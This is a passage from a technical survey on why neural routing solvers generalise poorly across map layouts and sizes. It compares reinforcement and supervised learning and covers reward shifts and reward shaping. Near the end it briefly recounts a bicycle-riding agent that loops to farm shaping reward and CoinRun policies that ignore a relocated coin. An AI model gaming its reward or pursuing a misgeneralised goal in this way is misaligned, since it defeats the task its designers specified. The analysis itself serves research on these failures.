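- For a clustered map, the generator picks a few centres and scatters the cities closely around them. A mixed map combines such clusters with uniformly placed cities.
- For an explosion, it picks a point and pushes all cities within a certain radius outwards, which leaves a round hole.
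- For an implosion, it pulls the cities within the radius towards the point, which makes a dense knot.
- For an expansion, it draws a random line across the map and pushes the cities near it away on both sides, which leaves an empty strip.
- For a grid, it picks a rectangle and rearranges the cities inside it into even rows and columns.

A layout's name doesn't specify details such as the number of clusters or the width of the hole. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes generators for several layouts and lets researchers supply their own. The "explosion" maps in two studies can therefore differ considerably.

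### Attention on larger maps

The number of cities also affects the network's arithmetic directly. In each attention layer, a softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so on a larger map more cities share the same total. Suppose one relevant city has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. Its weight among $n$ cities is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1},$$

which is 0.60 for 100 cities, 0.23 for 500 and 0.13 for 1,000. The layer's output is an average with these weights, so with 500 cities more than three quarters of it comes from cities that should hardly count.

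Xiao and colleagues describe this dilution with a bound on the entropy $H$, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If the scores $x_i$ have weights $p_i$ and lie between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, then

$$H = \ln \sum_j e^{x_j} - \sum_i p_i x_i \;\ge\; \ln n - (x_{\max} - x_{\min}).$$

This holds because each of the $n$ terms in the first sum is at least $e^{x_{\min}}$, and the average score cannot exceed $x_{\max}$. If the range of scores stays the same on larger maps, the lower bound rises with $\ln n$. The bound is loose, though. In the example above, the range is 5 and $\ln 100$ is 4.6, so the bound is negative, which is uninformative because entropy is never negative.

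Their experiment is better evidence. They multiplied the attention scores by $\ln n_{\text{test}} / \ln n_{\text{train}}$, which makes the weights more concentrated on larger maps. For a solver trained on 100 cities and tested on 500, the factor is 1.35, and the weight of the relevant city in the example rises back to 0.63. On 200-city maps, this reduced the gap of a POMO solver trained on 100 cities from 2.08% to 1.67% without retraining. Dilution therefore explains some of the loss on larger TSP maps, but the correction removed only a fifth of the gap.

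The same correction made POMO worse on the CVRP. It raised the gap from 11.3% to 15.4% for a version trained on 50 customers and tested on 200. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the correction makes the solver choose the depot more often, which adds loops to the route.

Cities that lie close together may cause a separate problem. They start with almost the same vectors, and repeated averaging in the attention layers can make the vectors even more alike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints Matrix Diffusion based Generative Neural Solver for Vehicle Routing Problems*, call this over-smoothing and argue that it makes the decoder's scores too similar to separate good choices from bad ones. For instance, if the scores of two cities differ by 0.1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. The researchers inferred over-smoothing from the kinds of problem on which solvers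 fail, and did not measure the similarity of the vectors directly.

### A fixed sweep around the map

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines how four solvers build their tours. Two of them, POMO and AM (the original Attention Model of Kool and colleagues), learn by reinforcement learning. Both encode the map once as fixed vectors, from which a small decoder chooses cities. The other two, LEHD and L2C-Insert, learn from solved examples instead. LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder") does most of its computation in the decoder, which processes the remaining cities again at every step. L2C-Insert can insert a new city anywhere in the partial tour, while the other three always add it at the end. For the TSP, all four solvers trained on uniform maps with 100 cities.

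The researchers first tracked the direction from the starting city to the current one. On average, POMO's tours turned clockwise around the start and AM's turned anticlockwise, while the other two solvers' tours had no consistent direction.

They also divided each map into nested layers. The outermost layer consists of the cities at the corners of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the cities. Removing those cities and repeating the process gives each deeper layer. AM and POMO moved between outer and deeper layers much more often than the other solvers, and the difference grew with the size of the map.

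Such a sweep is workable on a uniform map, because there are always more cities between the edge and the middle, but it causes unnecessary jumps between clusters on a clustered map.

To test how rigid the pattern was, Askari and colleagues replaced the solvers' vector for the starting city, where the tour must also end, with that of a city already visited. When the two cities lay in nearly opposite directions from the current one, POMO still visited the remaining cities in almost the same order. The longest sequence common to the old and new orders covered 96% of them. For LEHD the figure was 39%, and the solver often reversed its route to finish near the new endpoint.

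LEHD also seems to plan a few steps ahead. A linear classifier could predict from LEHD's internal vectors which city the model would choose two steps later, with about 80% accuracy. For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the next step.

Sensitivity to rotation is another sign of specialisation. Rotating a map does not change the length of its shortest tour, so a solver that relied only on the distances between cities would be unaffected. Askari and colleagues rotated each map to six angles and measured the difference between a solver's best and worst gaps. With 100 cities, POMO's average difference was 1.7 percentage points on uniform maps and 11.6 on clustered ones.

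### Gaps by layout and size

Askari and colleagues use two measures of a tour's shape alongside the optimality gap, one of which is the number of times the tour crosses itself. Suppose a tour goes from $A$ to $B$ and later from $C$ to $D$, and these two lines cross at $X$. The tour always gets shorter if it instead goes from $A$ to $C$, follows the stretch between $B$ and $C$ in reverse, and then goes from $B$ to $D$, because $AX + XC$ is longer than $AC$ and $BX + XD$ is longer than $BD$. An optimal tour on a flat map therefore has no crossings.

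The other measure is the rate of hull violations. An optimal tour visits the cities on the convex hull in their order around the edge, possibly with other cities in between, and a hull violation is a break in this order. For the CVRP, Askari and colleagues apply both measures to each vehicle's loop separately, since two loops may cross even in a good solution.

The table gives the solvers' average optimality gaps on the TSP, in percent, at the training size of 100 cities and at 500.

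| Layout | POMO, 100 | AM, 100 | LEHD, 100 | L2C-Insert, 100 | POMO, 500 | AM, 500 | LEHD, 500 | L2C-Insert, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 4.35 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 34.01 | 20.95 | 1.62 | 2.19 |
| Grid | 0.90 | 4.32 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 26.94 | 21.14 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Implosion | 0.87 | 4.50 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 32.98 | 34.14 | 3.80 | 4.30 |
| Explosion | 2.12 | 6.55 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 33.14 | 18.78 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
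| Expansion | 4.59 | 12.63 | 5.16 | 2.55 | 34.72 | 18.27 | 2.72 | 2.29 |
| Mixed | 4.77 | 7.24 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 35.67 | 21.33 | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Clustered | 7.00 | 41.40 | 1.49 | 1.06 | 43.54 | 51.78 | 5.41 | 5.58 |

These gaps were measured using a single greedy tour per map. POMO normally also tries extra starting cities and rotated or reflected copies of the map, which removes much of the gap. With these, its gap on the clustered maps of Xiao and colleagues was 1.97%, compared with 7.00% here, although the two test sets may differ.

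At 100 cities, grid and implosion maps were about as easy as uniform ones for all four solvers. Clustering was the hardest change for POMO and AM, and expansion was the hardest for the other two.

The next table separates the effect of adding cities from the effect of changing their layout. The size column shows how much the gap grows from 100 to 500 uniformly distributed cities. The other columns show how much further it grows when the 500 cities follow a different distribution. All figures are in percentage points.

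| Solver | 100 to 500 uniform cities | Further cost of clustering | Further cost, average of six layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 33.2 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| AM | 16.6 | 30.8 | 6.6 |
| LEHD | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| L2C-Insert | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of cities worsens POMO's results far more than changing their layout. POMO does so badly on 500 uniformly distributed cities that most changes of layout make little further difference. For the other three solvers, clustering worsens results more than the increase in size does. At 1,000 cities, POMO's gap was 52% on uniform maps and 66% on clustered ones, while LEHD's was 3.2% and 9.6%.

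Layouts are harder to compare across sizes. On expansion maps, LEHD's gap fell from 5.16% at 100 cities to 1.52% at 200, and its rate of hull violations fell from 50% to 1%. All four solvers had smaller gaps on the larger expansion maps, so the generator's settings probably changed with size. Comparing layouts at the same size, as in the last two columns, avoids this problem.

The shape of the tours explains some of their extra length. On uniform maps, POMO's tours averaged 0.06 crossings at 100 cities and 50 at 500, while LEHD's averaged 0.75 at 500. Hull violations are less informative about overall quality. AM's hull-violation rate was only 1% on 500 uniform cities, but its tours were still 21% too long. Clustering raised POMO's rate from 16% to 60%, which is consistent with the idea that its sweep no longer suits the map.

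Askari and colleagues then retrained POMO on clustered maps. It kept its sweep but now moved between the layers within one cluster before going on to the next. At 100 cities, its gap fell from 7.0% to 2.6% on clustered maps but rose from 0.85% to 3.2% on uniform ones. At 500 cities, both gaps fell, from 43.5% to 24.7% on clustered maps and from 34.0% to 24.6% on uniform ones. LEHD, retrained in the same way, improved on clustered and expansion maps with 100 cities but got slightly worse on the other five layouts. At 500 cities, it improved on all seven.

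The researchers suggest that training on clusters may lead a solver to treat a large map as a set of smaller ones. A simpler explanation is that a clustered map with 100 cities already contains distances as short as those on a much larger uniform map. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that changing the training maps changes the solver's strategy, even with the same network and training method.

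In the CVRP, POMO's gap on uniform maps was 3% with 100 customers, 40% with 500 and 302% with 1,000, which means routes about four times as long as the reference. The gap was also 66% with 20 customers, so it can grow with fewer customers as well as with more. Askari and colleagues do not give the training size for these solvers, but POMO's results suggest it was 100. LEHD's gap on uniform maps stayed between 3.3% and 5.7% from 20 to 1,000 customers, but it reached 10.8% on clustered maps with 1,000 customers.

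### Demands and route lengths

CVRPs can differ in more than the layout of their customers. Wang and colleagues tested POMO on XML100, a public set of 10,000 problems with 100 customers each that vary in depot position, customer layout, demands and route length. POMO had trained on the usual uniform maps with varied demands, which give about ten customers per route. With greedy decoding and no rotated or reflected copies, its gap was 4.1% on new problems of the kind it trained on and 9.2% on XML100.

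Layout had a fairly small effect. The average gap was 8.3% for randomly placed customers and 10.6% for clustered ones. Demand mattered more. The gap was 14.1% when every customer had a demand of one unit, and 6.6% to 8.5% for most of the more varied demands. Route length mattered most. The gap was lowest, at 5.2%, for medium-length routes, and rose to 9.2% for the shortest and 17.5% for the longest.

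Each of these averages covers many combinations of the other features, so the differences are unlikely to come from one unusual group of problems. A test that changes only the layout can therefore miss most of a CVRP solver's specialisation. Identical demands may be difficult because they remove a feature that helps the network tell customers apart, which would fit the over-smoothing explanation. Early mistakes can also affect more later choices on long routes.

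### Public benchmarks and simple rules

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared neural solvers with two simple rules. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the tour always goes next to the closest unvisited city. Random insertion adds cities in random order, putting each one where it lengthens the tour least.

On uniform maps, every neural solver that builds a tour from scratch beat the simple heuristic of its own type. With 1,000 cities, LEHD had a gap of 3.1%, compared with 25.0% for nearest neighbour, and L2C-Insert had a gap of 4.8%, compared with 13.1% for random insertion.

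Ba and colleagues then tested released models on 228 TSP maps from public collections. The maps had up to 100,000 cities and included real countries and circuit layouts. The models had trained on uniform maps and received no further training. A solver failed on a map if it ran out of memory or time, or its gap exceeded 100%. The table gives each method's average gap, in percent, over the maps it solved. L2R is a solver trained by reinforcement learning that considers only nearby cities at each step.

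| Method | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Maps solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 228 |
| Random insertion | 10.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 228 |
| LEHD | 4.9 | 20.1 | 49.4 | 186 |
| L2C-Insert | 4.4 | 18.1 | 30.9 | 228 |
| L2R | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 228 |

On maps with at least 1,000 cities, both LEHD and L2C-Insert did worse than random insertion, and on the largest maps they also did worse than nearest neighbour. LEHD solved only 11 of the 50 largest maps, so its average for them overstates how well it did.

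L2C-Insert had a gap of 4.8% on 1,000 uniformly distributed cities and 7.8% on 10,000, but 18.1% on benchmark maps between those sizes. Most of the benchmark gap must therefore come from how the cities are arranged, not from their number. The gaps of the simple rules, which have no training distribution, changed much less between uniform and benchmark maps.

Ba and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is overfitting to a narrow training distribution rather than a basic limit of neural solvers. L2R's results are evidence against a basic limit, since L2R also trained on uniform maps and still beat both rules at every size. The survey did not retrain any solver on wider data, so its experiments cannot confirm the cause. The retraining experiments with POMO and LEHD provide more direct evidence, though on artificial maps.

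According to the survey, researchers also do not yet systematically understand which factors shape a distribution of problems or how the distribution affects a solver's performance. This makes it difficult to choose representative training maps. A layout is not necessarily hard just because it was absent from training. For POMO with 100 cities, a grid added 0.05 percentage points to the gap, while clustering added more than 6.

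## Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

In the tests by Askari and colleagues, the two solvers that transferred worst, POMO and AM, were trained with reinforcement learning, while LEHD and L2C-Insert learned from solved examples. The solvers also have different networks, so these results can't show whether the training method caused the difference. A fair test keeps the network and the training problems the same and changes only how the network learns.

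Pan and colleagues write that models "trained purely with RL" tend to overfit, but they cite Zhou and colleagues for this claim and do not test reinforcement learning against supervised learning themselves.

### What the cited paper blames

Zhou and colleagues describe neural routing solvers as programs that learn "with supervised learning or reinforcement learning". They observe that most of these solvers are trained and tested on problems of a single size and distribution, "and thus suffer from poor generalization". Their explanation concerns the training problems and applies to solvers trained either way.

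Their two examples, the Attention Model and POMO, are trained with reinforcement learning, which may be why Pan and colleagues repeated the claim in a narrower form. But the original paper doesn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, so it cannot show that either causes more overfitting.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy also keeps reinforcement learning. They train POMO with its usual loss, but on many sizes and layouts. The same wider training improved generalisation in L2D, a method that splits a large CVRP into subproblems and passes them to a conventional solver. L2D learns to select subproblems by supervised learning.

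### Why supervised solvers can specialise too

Supervised learning and REINFORCE have more in common than their names suggest. Both change the network's parameters in a direction of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\sum_\tau w(x,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the training distribution, the sum runs over the tours used for training on map $x$, and $w$ is the weight of each tour. In supervised learning there is one tour per map, which comes from a conventional solver and has a weight of 1. In REINFORCE the tours are samples from the policy, and each one's weight is its advantage divided by the number of samples. A third method, self-labelling, also samples tours from the policy, but gives the shortest a weight of 1 and discards the rest.

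All three methods average over $p$ in the same way. If $p$ produces only uniform maps, none of them penalises a solver for doing badly on clustered ones.

Supervised solvers do specialise in practice. For example, retraining LEHD, a supervised solver, on clustered maps made it slightly worse on most other layouts of the same size.

The weights still matter because they determine which tours the network learns from. Two solvers trained on the same maps could therefore behave differently on maps that $p$ leaves out, and only experiments can show which does better.

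### Comparisons between different solvers

Pan and colleagues tested both kinds of solver on problems with up to about 1,000 cities or customers from TSPLib and CVRPLib, two public collections of routing problems. The table gives some of the average optimality gaps, in percent. Sym-NCO is a variant of POMO that makes more use of symmetries such as rotation, and ELG adds a second policy that takes only the neighbourhood of the current city as input. BQ-NCO and DIFUSCO are supervised solvers. DIFUSCO uses a diffusion model to score all possible links between cities at once.

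| Solver | Training | TSPLib, up to 200 cities | TSPLib, over 200 | TSPLib, all | CVRPLib, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Reinforcement | 3.07 | 13.35 | 7.45 | 10.37 |
| Sym-NCO | Reinforcement | 2.88 | 15.35 | 8.29 | 23.32 |
| ELG | Reinforcement | 1.12 | 5.90 | 3.08 | 6.03 |
| LEHD | Supervised | 2.03 | 3.12 | 2.50 | 12.25 |
| BQ-NCO | Supervised | 1.62 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 10.89 |
| DIFUSCO | Supervised | 1.84 | 10.83 | 5.77 | – |

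On TSPLib, LEHD's gap is a third of POMO's. On CVRPLib the order reverses, and ELG, which is trained with reinforcement learning, beats both supervised solvers by a wide margin. ELG also beats DIFUSCO on TSPLib. Solvers with the same kind of training differ from each other at least as much as the supervised group differs from the reinforcement-learning group.

The table cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the network. LEHD's lead on the TSP could come from its supervised training or from its heavier decoder.

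The choice of network alone can have a large effect on generalization. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained several networks by supervised learning on maps of 20 to 50 cities and tested them on maps of up to 200. The networks differed in how they combined information from neighbouring cities. This made no difference on maps of the sizes used in training. On larger maps, a network that added up the neighbours' vectors did worse than one that ignored the neighbours, while one that took the largest value in each position did well. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so larger maps produce vectors with larger values than the later layers received in training.

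### The same network trained both ways

Fu, Qiu and Zha (2020) made the opposite complaint in *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances*, writing that supervised TSP solvers "suffer seriously from the lack of generalization ability". Their own solver was also supervised, and it handled large maps by dividing them into pieces and merging the results.

Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) had already run a controlled comparison in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*. They trained the Attention Model separately by REINFORCE and by supervised learning from optimal tours, on uniform maps with 20, 50 or 100 cities. The table gives the optimality gaps, in percent, with greedy decoding and beam search. Beam search here keeps the 1,280 most probable partial tours at each step and returns the best complete one.

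| Cities in training | Cities in test | Supervised, greedy | REINFORCE, greedy | Supervised, beam | REINFORCE, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 32.3 | 15.2 | 27.9 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 48.7 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

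With greedy decoding, REINFORCE transferred better than the supervised solver in all six cases. It also did better at the training size (last row), so part of its lead comes from producing better greedy tours in general. With beam search, the supervised solver did better at the training size and in four of the six transfers. REINFORCE did better in the other two, which were the largest jumps, between 20 and 100 cities. On maps of 150 to 500 cities, REINFORCE did better with both decoding methods.

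Joshi and colleagues concluded that models trained on rewards learn more general patterns, while models trained to imitate optimal tours overfit to one problem size. Changing the type of encoder made little difference.

The training data differed somewhat, however. The supervised solver went through a fixed set of 1 million maps 100 times, so it could memorise them. REINFORCE had almost no opportunity to memorise because it received new maps throughout, about 100 million in all.

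In 2020 experiments by Joshi and colleagues, solvers trained by reinforcement learning kept improving with more training, both at the training sizes and on 100-city maps. The supervised solvers stopped improving, which the researchers attribute to the limited supply of solved maps. These results suggest that reinforcement learning's practical advantage here comes from the amount of data it can train on, since it needs no solved maps.

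Supervised training also has a weakness that helps explain the poor greedy results, which is that the network never has to continue from its own mistakes. At each training step, it predicts the next city of an optimal tour from the part of that tour already completed. If it leaves the optimal tour at 1% of steps, about $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of its 100-city tours will contain at least one departure, after which it must continue from a kind of partial tour absent from its training. Beam search reduces the harm by keeping alternatives. REINFORCE trains on the policy's own tours, including those with mistakes.

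Self-labelling removes both differences because, like reinforcement learning, it uses the policy's own tours and needs no solved maps. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training POMO's network, a self-labelling method called SLIM and POMO's usual REINFORCE. Both versions trained on uniform maps and used eight rotated or reflected copies of each test map. The table gives their optimality gaps in percent.

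| Test maps | POMO with REINFORCE | POMO with SLIM |
|---|---|---|
| New uniform maps, 100 cities | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| TSPLib, smallest maps | 2.36 | 1.36 |
| TSPLib, next group, under 200 cities | 3.08 | 5.24 |
| TSPLib, 200 to 499 cities | 14.81 | 16.99 |
| TSPLib, 500 cities or more | 30.14 | 55.57 |

REINFORCE transferred better than SLIM on all but the smallest TSPLib maps. Its lead was about 2 percentage points in the two middle size groups and 25 points on the largest maps. SLIM was already 1 point behind on new uniform maps, so the 2-point leads are only weak evidence of a difference in transfer. The 25-point lead is harder to explain by that existing gap.

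Pan and colleagues' reason for their claim is that preference training avoids the need for ground-truth rewards. SLIM also learns from a comparison rather than from the size of a reward, because it uses tour lengths only to find the shortest tour. It still transferred worse than REINFORCE in three of the four groups, so removing reward sizes from the training signal is not enough to improve transfer. Preference training may behave differently, because it also learns from the tours that lose the comparison, which SLIM discards.

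### Learning Procgen from recordings

Games allow a different comparison, because a policy can learn either by playing or from recordings of another player. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning in which the network learns to predict the recorded action. Offline reinforcement learning also uses recordings, but takes the rewards in them into account. Online reinforcement learning, such as PPO, collects new experience as it trains.

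Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded fully trained PPO policies playing 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, in datasets of 1 million steps each. They then trained new policies on the recordings and tested them on 100 unseen levels. On both the training levels and the unseen ones, behaviour cloning beat three offline reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO beat every method that learned from recordings.

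Perfect recordings favour imitation, so the researchers also mixed in recordings of a PPO policy that scored half as much. Rewards should help here, because they distinguish the behaviour worth copying from the rest. Behaviour cloning still did best on unseen levels, but the generalisation gap was about the same for all methods, so they differed mainly in how well they had learned the training levels. When the researchers trained and tested on a single level with mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behaviour cloning in most games, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its weaker results on unseen levels.

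The best and worst methods in this comparison both learn from rewards, so the use of rewards cannot explain the ranking. Unlike the offline methods, PPO trains in the states its own mistakes lead to. It also had an advantage because it produced the recordings the other methods learned from. Every offline method did better on unseen levels when trained on recordings from more levels. Adding more recordings from the same levels did not improve those results.

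Imitation can also fail on new levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), behaviour cloning scored an average of 2.1 on unseen levels of Heist. Keshari's random player scored 3.2 in the same game, though the two studies may have used different settings. *Imagined Autocurricula* trains its own policies on the most informative episodes simulated by a learned model of the game. This method beat the offline reinforcement-learning methods in all seven games tested.

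Offline reinforcement learning has a possible cause of failure that imitation lacks. It cannot try actions missing from the recordings, so many methods deliberately give those actions low values. Some researchers have blamed this practice, called pessimism, for poor generalisation. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it follows the symmetries of the problem.

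Weltevrede and colleagues use the example of a robot arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. In training, the arm's shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. The right movement relative to the arm is the same everywhere. They trained networks on values that were deliberately too low. When the values were too low in the same way at all four points, the arm did almost as well as possible from new positions, even when the error was ten times the largest possible return. When the errors differed between the points, test performance fell as the errors grew.

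This failure comes partly from the data, because uneven recordings make the pessimism uneven. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion, that offline policies often fail because they meet states outside their training data, and that recordings covering more states can help even if the recorded play is worse.

### Fine-tuning language and vision models

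Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward, usually for a correct final result.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. When the rules or the images changed, models trained by reinforcement learning performed better than those trained by SFT, which appeared to have memorised the training rules. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about routing solvers.

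The comparison is not entirely clean, because it is between reinforcement learning after SFT and SFT alone. Without SFT first, the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to achieve its gains.

A reply, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), looks for the explanation in the training data. It studies models that take both images and text, and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the generalisation gap. It also cites earlier results in which relatively small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

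Reinforcement learning does some filtering automatically. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the baseline is the average reward for the problem, and the model answers correctly with probability $q$. A correct answer then has an advantage of $1-q$ and a wrong one $-q$, so the average size of the advantage is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

This is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.18 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Ordinary SFT trains on every example regardless of whether the model can already solve it. The two methods therefore weight the same problems differently, and some of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning may come from this weighting.

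### How much to attribute to each

Reinforcement learning generalised worse than the alternative in Procgen when it learned only from recordings, on the smallest TSPLib maps, and between similar map sizes when the solver used beam search. It generalised better in most of the other comparisons. Changing the training maps has a more consistent effect. Xiao and colleagues trained versions of POMO on different kinds of map, using the same network and REINFORCE throughout, and each version did best on the kind it had trained on. Narrow training data therefore explains the specialisation of routing solvers better than reinforcement learning does.

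Some causes of overfitting are specific to reinforcement learning, such as a value function that recognises levels or a policy that stops visiting parts of a game as it improves. The evidence for them comes mainly from memorisation in games. POMO has no value network, so the first cause does not apply to it. It does choose its own training tours, but so does SLIM, which mostly transferred worse than POMO.

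A new training method could reduce specialisation even if reinforcement learning did not cause it. The case for preference training therefore depends on direct comparisons with REINFORCE that use the same network and training maps.

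## When the reward changes and the policy does not

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the problems changed between training and test while the aim stayed the same. Pan and colleagues also mention "different reward functions", which suggests a change in the aim itself (a reward shift). A policy fails after a reward shift for a simpler reason than specialisation. The reward affects a policy only through training updates. During a test, researchers compute the reward only to score the policy, which never receives it.

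### Two goals on one grid

A player starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid and moves one cell at a time. The top-left corner is A, the bottom-right corner is B, and entering either one ends the episode. In training, entering A gives a reward of 1 and entering B gives 0. A is two moves away, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the best possible return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and a well-trained policy moves the player up from the starting cell.

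Now suppose the reward is 1 at B and 0 at A. Moving right twice would earn 0.9, but the policy goes up to A as competently as before and earns 0.

Training on both rewards does not solve the problem if the policy's input doesn't show which one applies. Suppose a coin toss picks one of the two rewards for each episode. The starting cell looks the same either way, and whichever corner the policy reaches is rewarded only half the time, so its average return is at most 0.45. If the input also shows which corner is rewarded, the policy can get a return of 0.9 in every episode.

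Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, turn this into a rule that tests should be designed so that a single policy can be optimal on every training and test problem. They assume this holds in supervised learning, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog after its brightness changes. It can fail in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot that receives only the current positions and velocities of its joints cannot tell low gravity from high gravity, although the two call for different movements. Irpan and Song propose giving the policy the changed parameter as an input, or enough of its history to work the parameter out.

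In routing, the rule separates a change in the cities' layout from a change in the dispatcher's aim. If the layout changes from uniform to clustered, the network receives the new coordinates, which are all it needs to determine the shortest tour. One policy could therefore be optimal on both layouts, and better training might find it. If the dispatcher's aim changes, the coordinates stay the same, so no policy with POMO's inputs can be optimal for both aims, however it is trained.

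### The reward as a description of the task

The grid also shows why a reward is easier to reuse than a policy. Suppose a wall now fills the cell between the start and A, and the reward for entering A is 1 again. An agent following the old policy will walk up into the wall forever. But the reward still describes the task correctly, and a planning program given this reward and the new map will find the detour right, up, up, left, for a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

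Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. They called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) still gives this as the main strength of learning rewards, whether from demonstrations or comparisons.

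The advantage is limited because a reward does not specify how to act. After each change, someone has to plan or train again, and for a neural routing solver, training takes most of the compute.

Nor can one recover the reward from the policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states, and $P_a$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

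$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state under the policy, so the condition requires the next state after $a_1$ to be at least as valuable, on average, as the next state after any other action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for every policy. If $R$ satisfies it, so does $10R$. A policy is therefore consistent with many rewards, and some of them would make different behaviour optimal in a new environment.

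### Harmless and harmful changes to a reward

Some changes to a reward, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, don't change which policies are optimal. This scaling can still change the size of the training updates.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, because it raises the value of every state by the same amount, which cancels in Ng and Russell's condition. It can change the optimal policy in a task that the player can prolong. If every move on the grid earns an extra 1, going straight to A returns $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, while wandering forever returns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. In the TSP, every tour of 100 cities has 100 legs, so a constant per leg adds the same amount to every tour and doesn't change which one is best.

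A less obvious case is reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards along the way to guide a learner whose real reward comes late. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward. The safe form uses a potential $\Phi$, which is a number for each state. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

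$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in the states that end an episode, the total added to the return is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the player does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

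On the grid, give the cell between the start and A a potential of 0.5 and every other cell a potential of zero. Entering the cell earns an extra $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Leaving it costs 0.5 one move later, which the discount reduces to 0.45, so the route to A gains nothing overall. Now pay the 0.45 for entering the cell and drop the charge for leaving. Going to A returns $0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35$. Stepping in and out of the cell for ever returns

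$$0.45\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.37,$$

so the best policy never reaches the goal. In a well-known case from 1998, a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead and collected the shaping reward again on each loop.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies. Changes outside that set can alter the best action, for example moving the reward from A to B, reversing its sign, or giving energy use more weight relative to speed.

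### The moved coin

A policy can also behave as if the reward had changed when it has not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using OpenAI's platform game CoinRun. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. They trained PPO policies with an IMPALA network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random reachable place.

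The policies still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. In Cobbe and colleagues' earlier CoinRun experiments, the deeper network had almost no generalisation gap after training on 16,000 levels, and these policies trained on six times as many. Those earlier experiments could not have revealed the problem because their unseen levels also had the coin at the far right.

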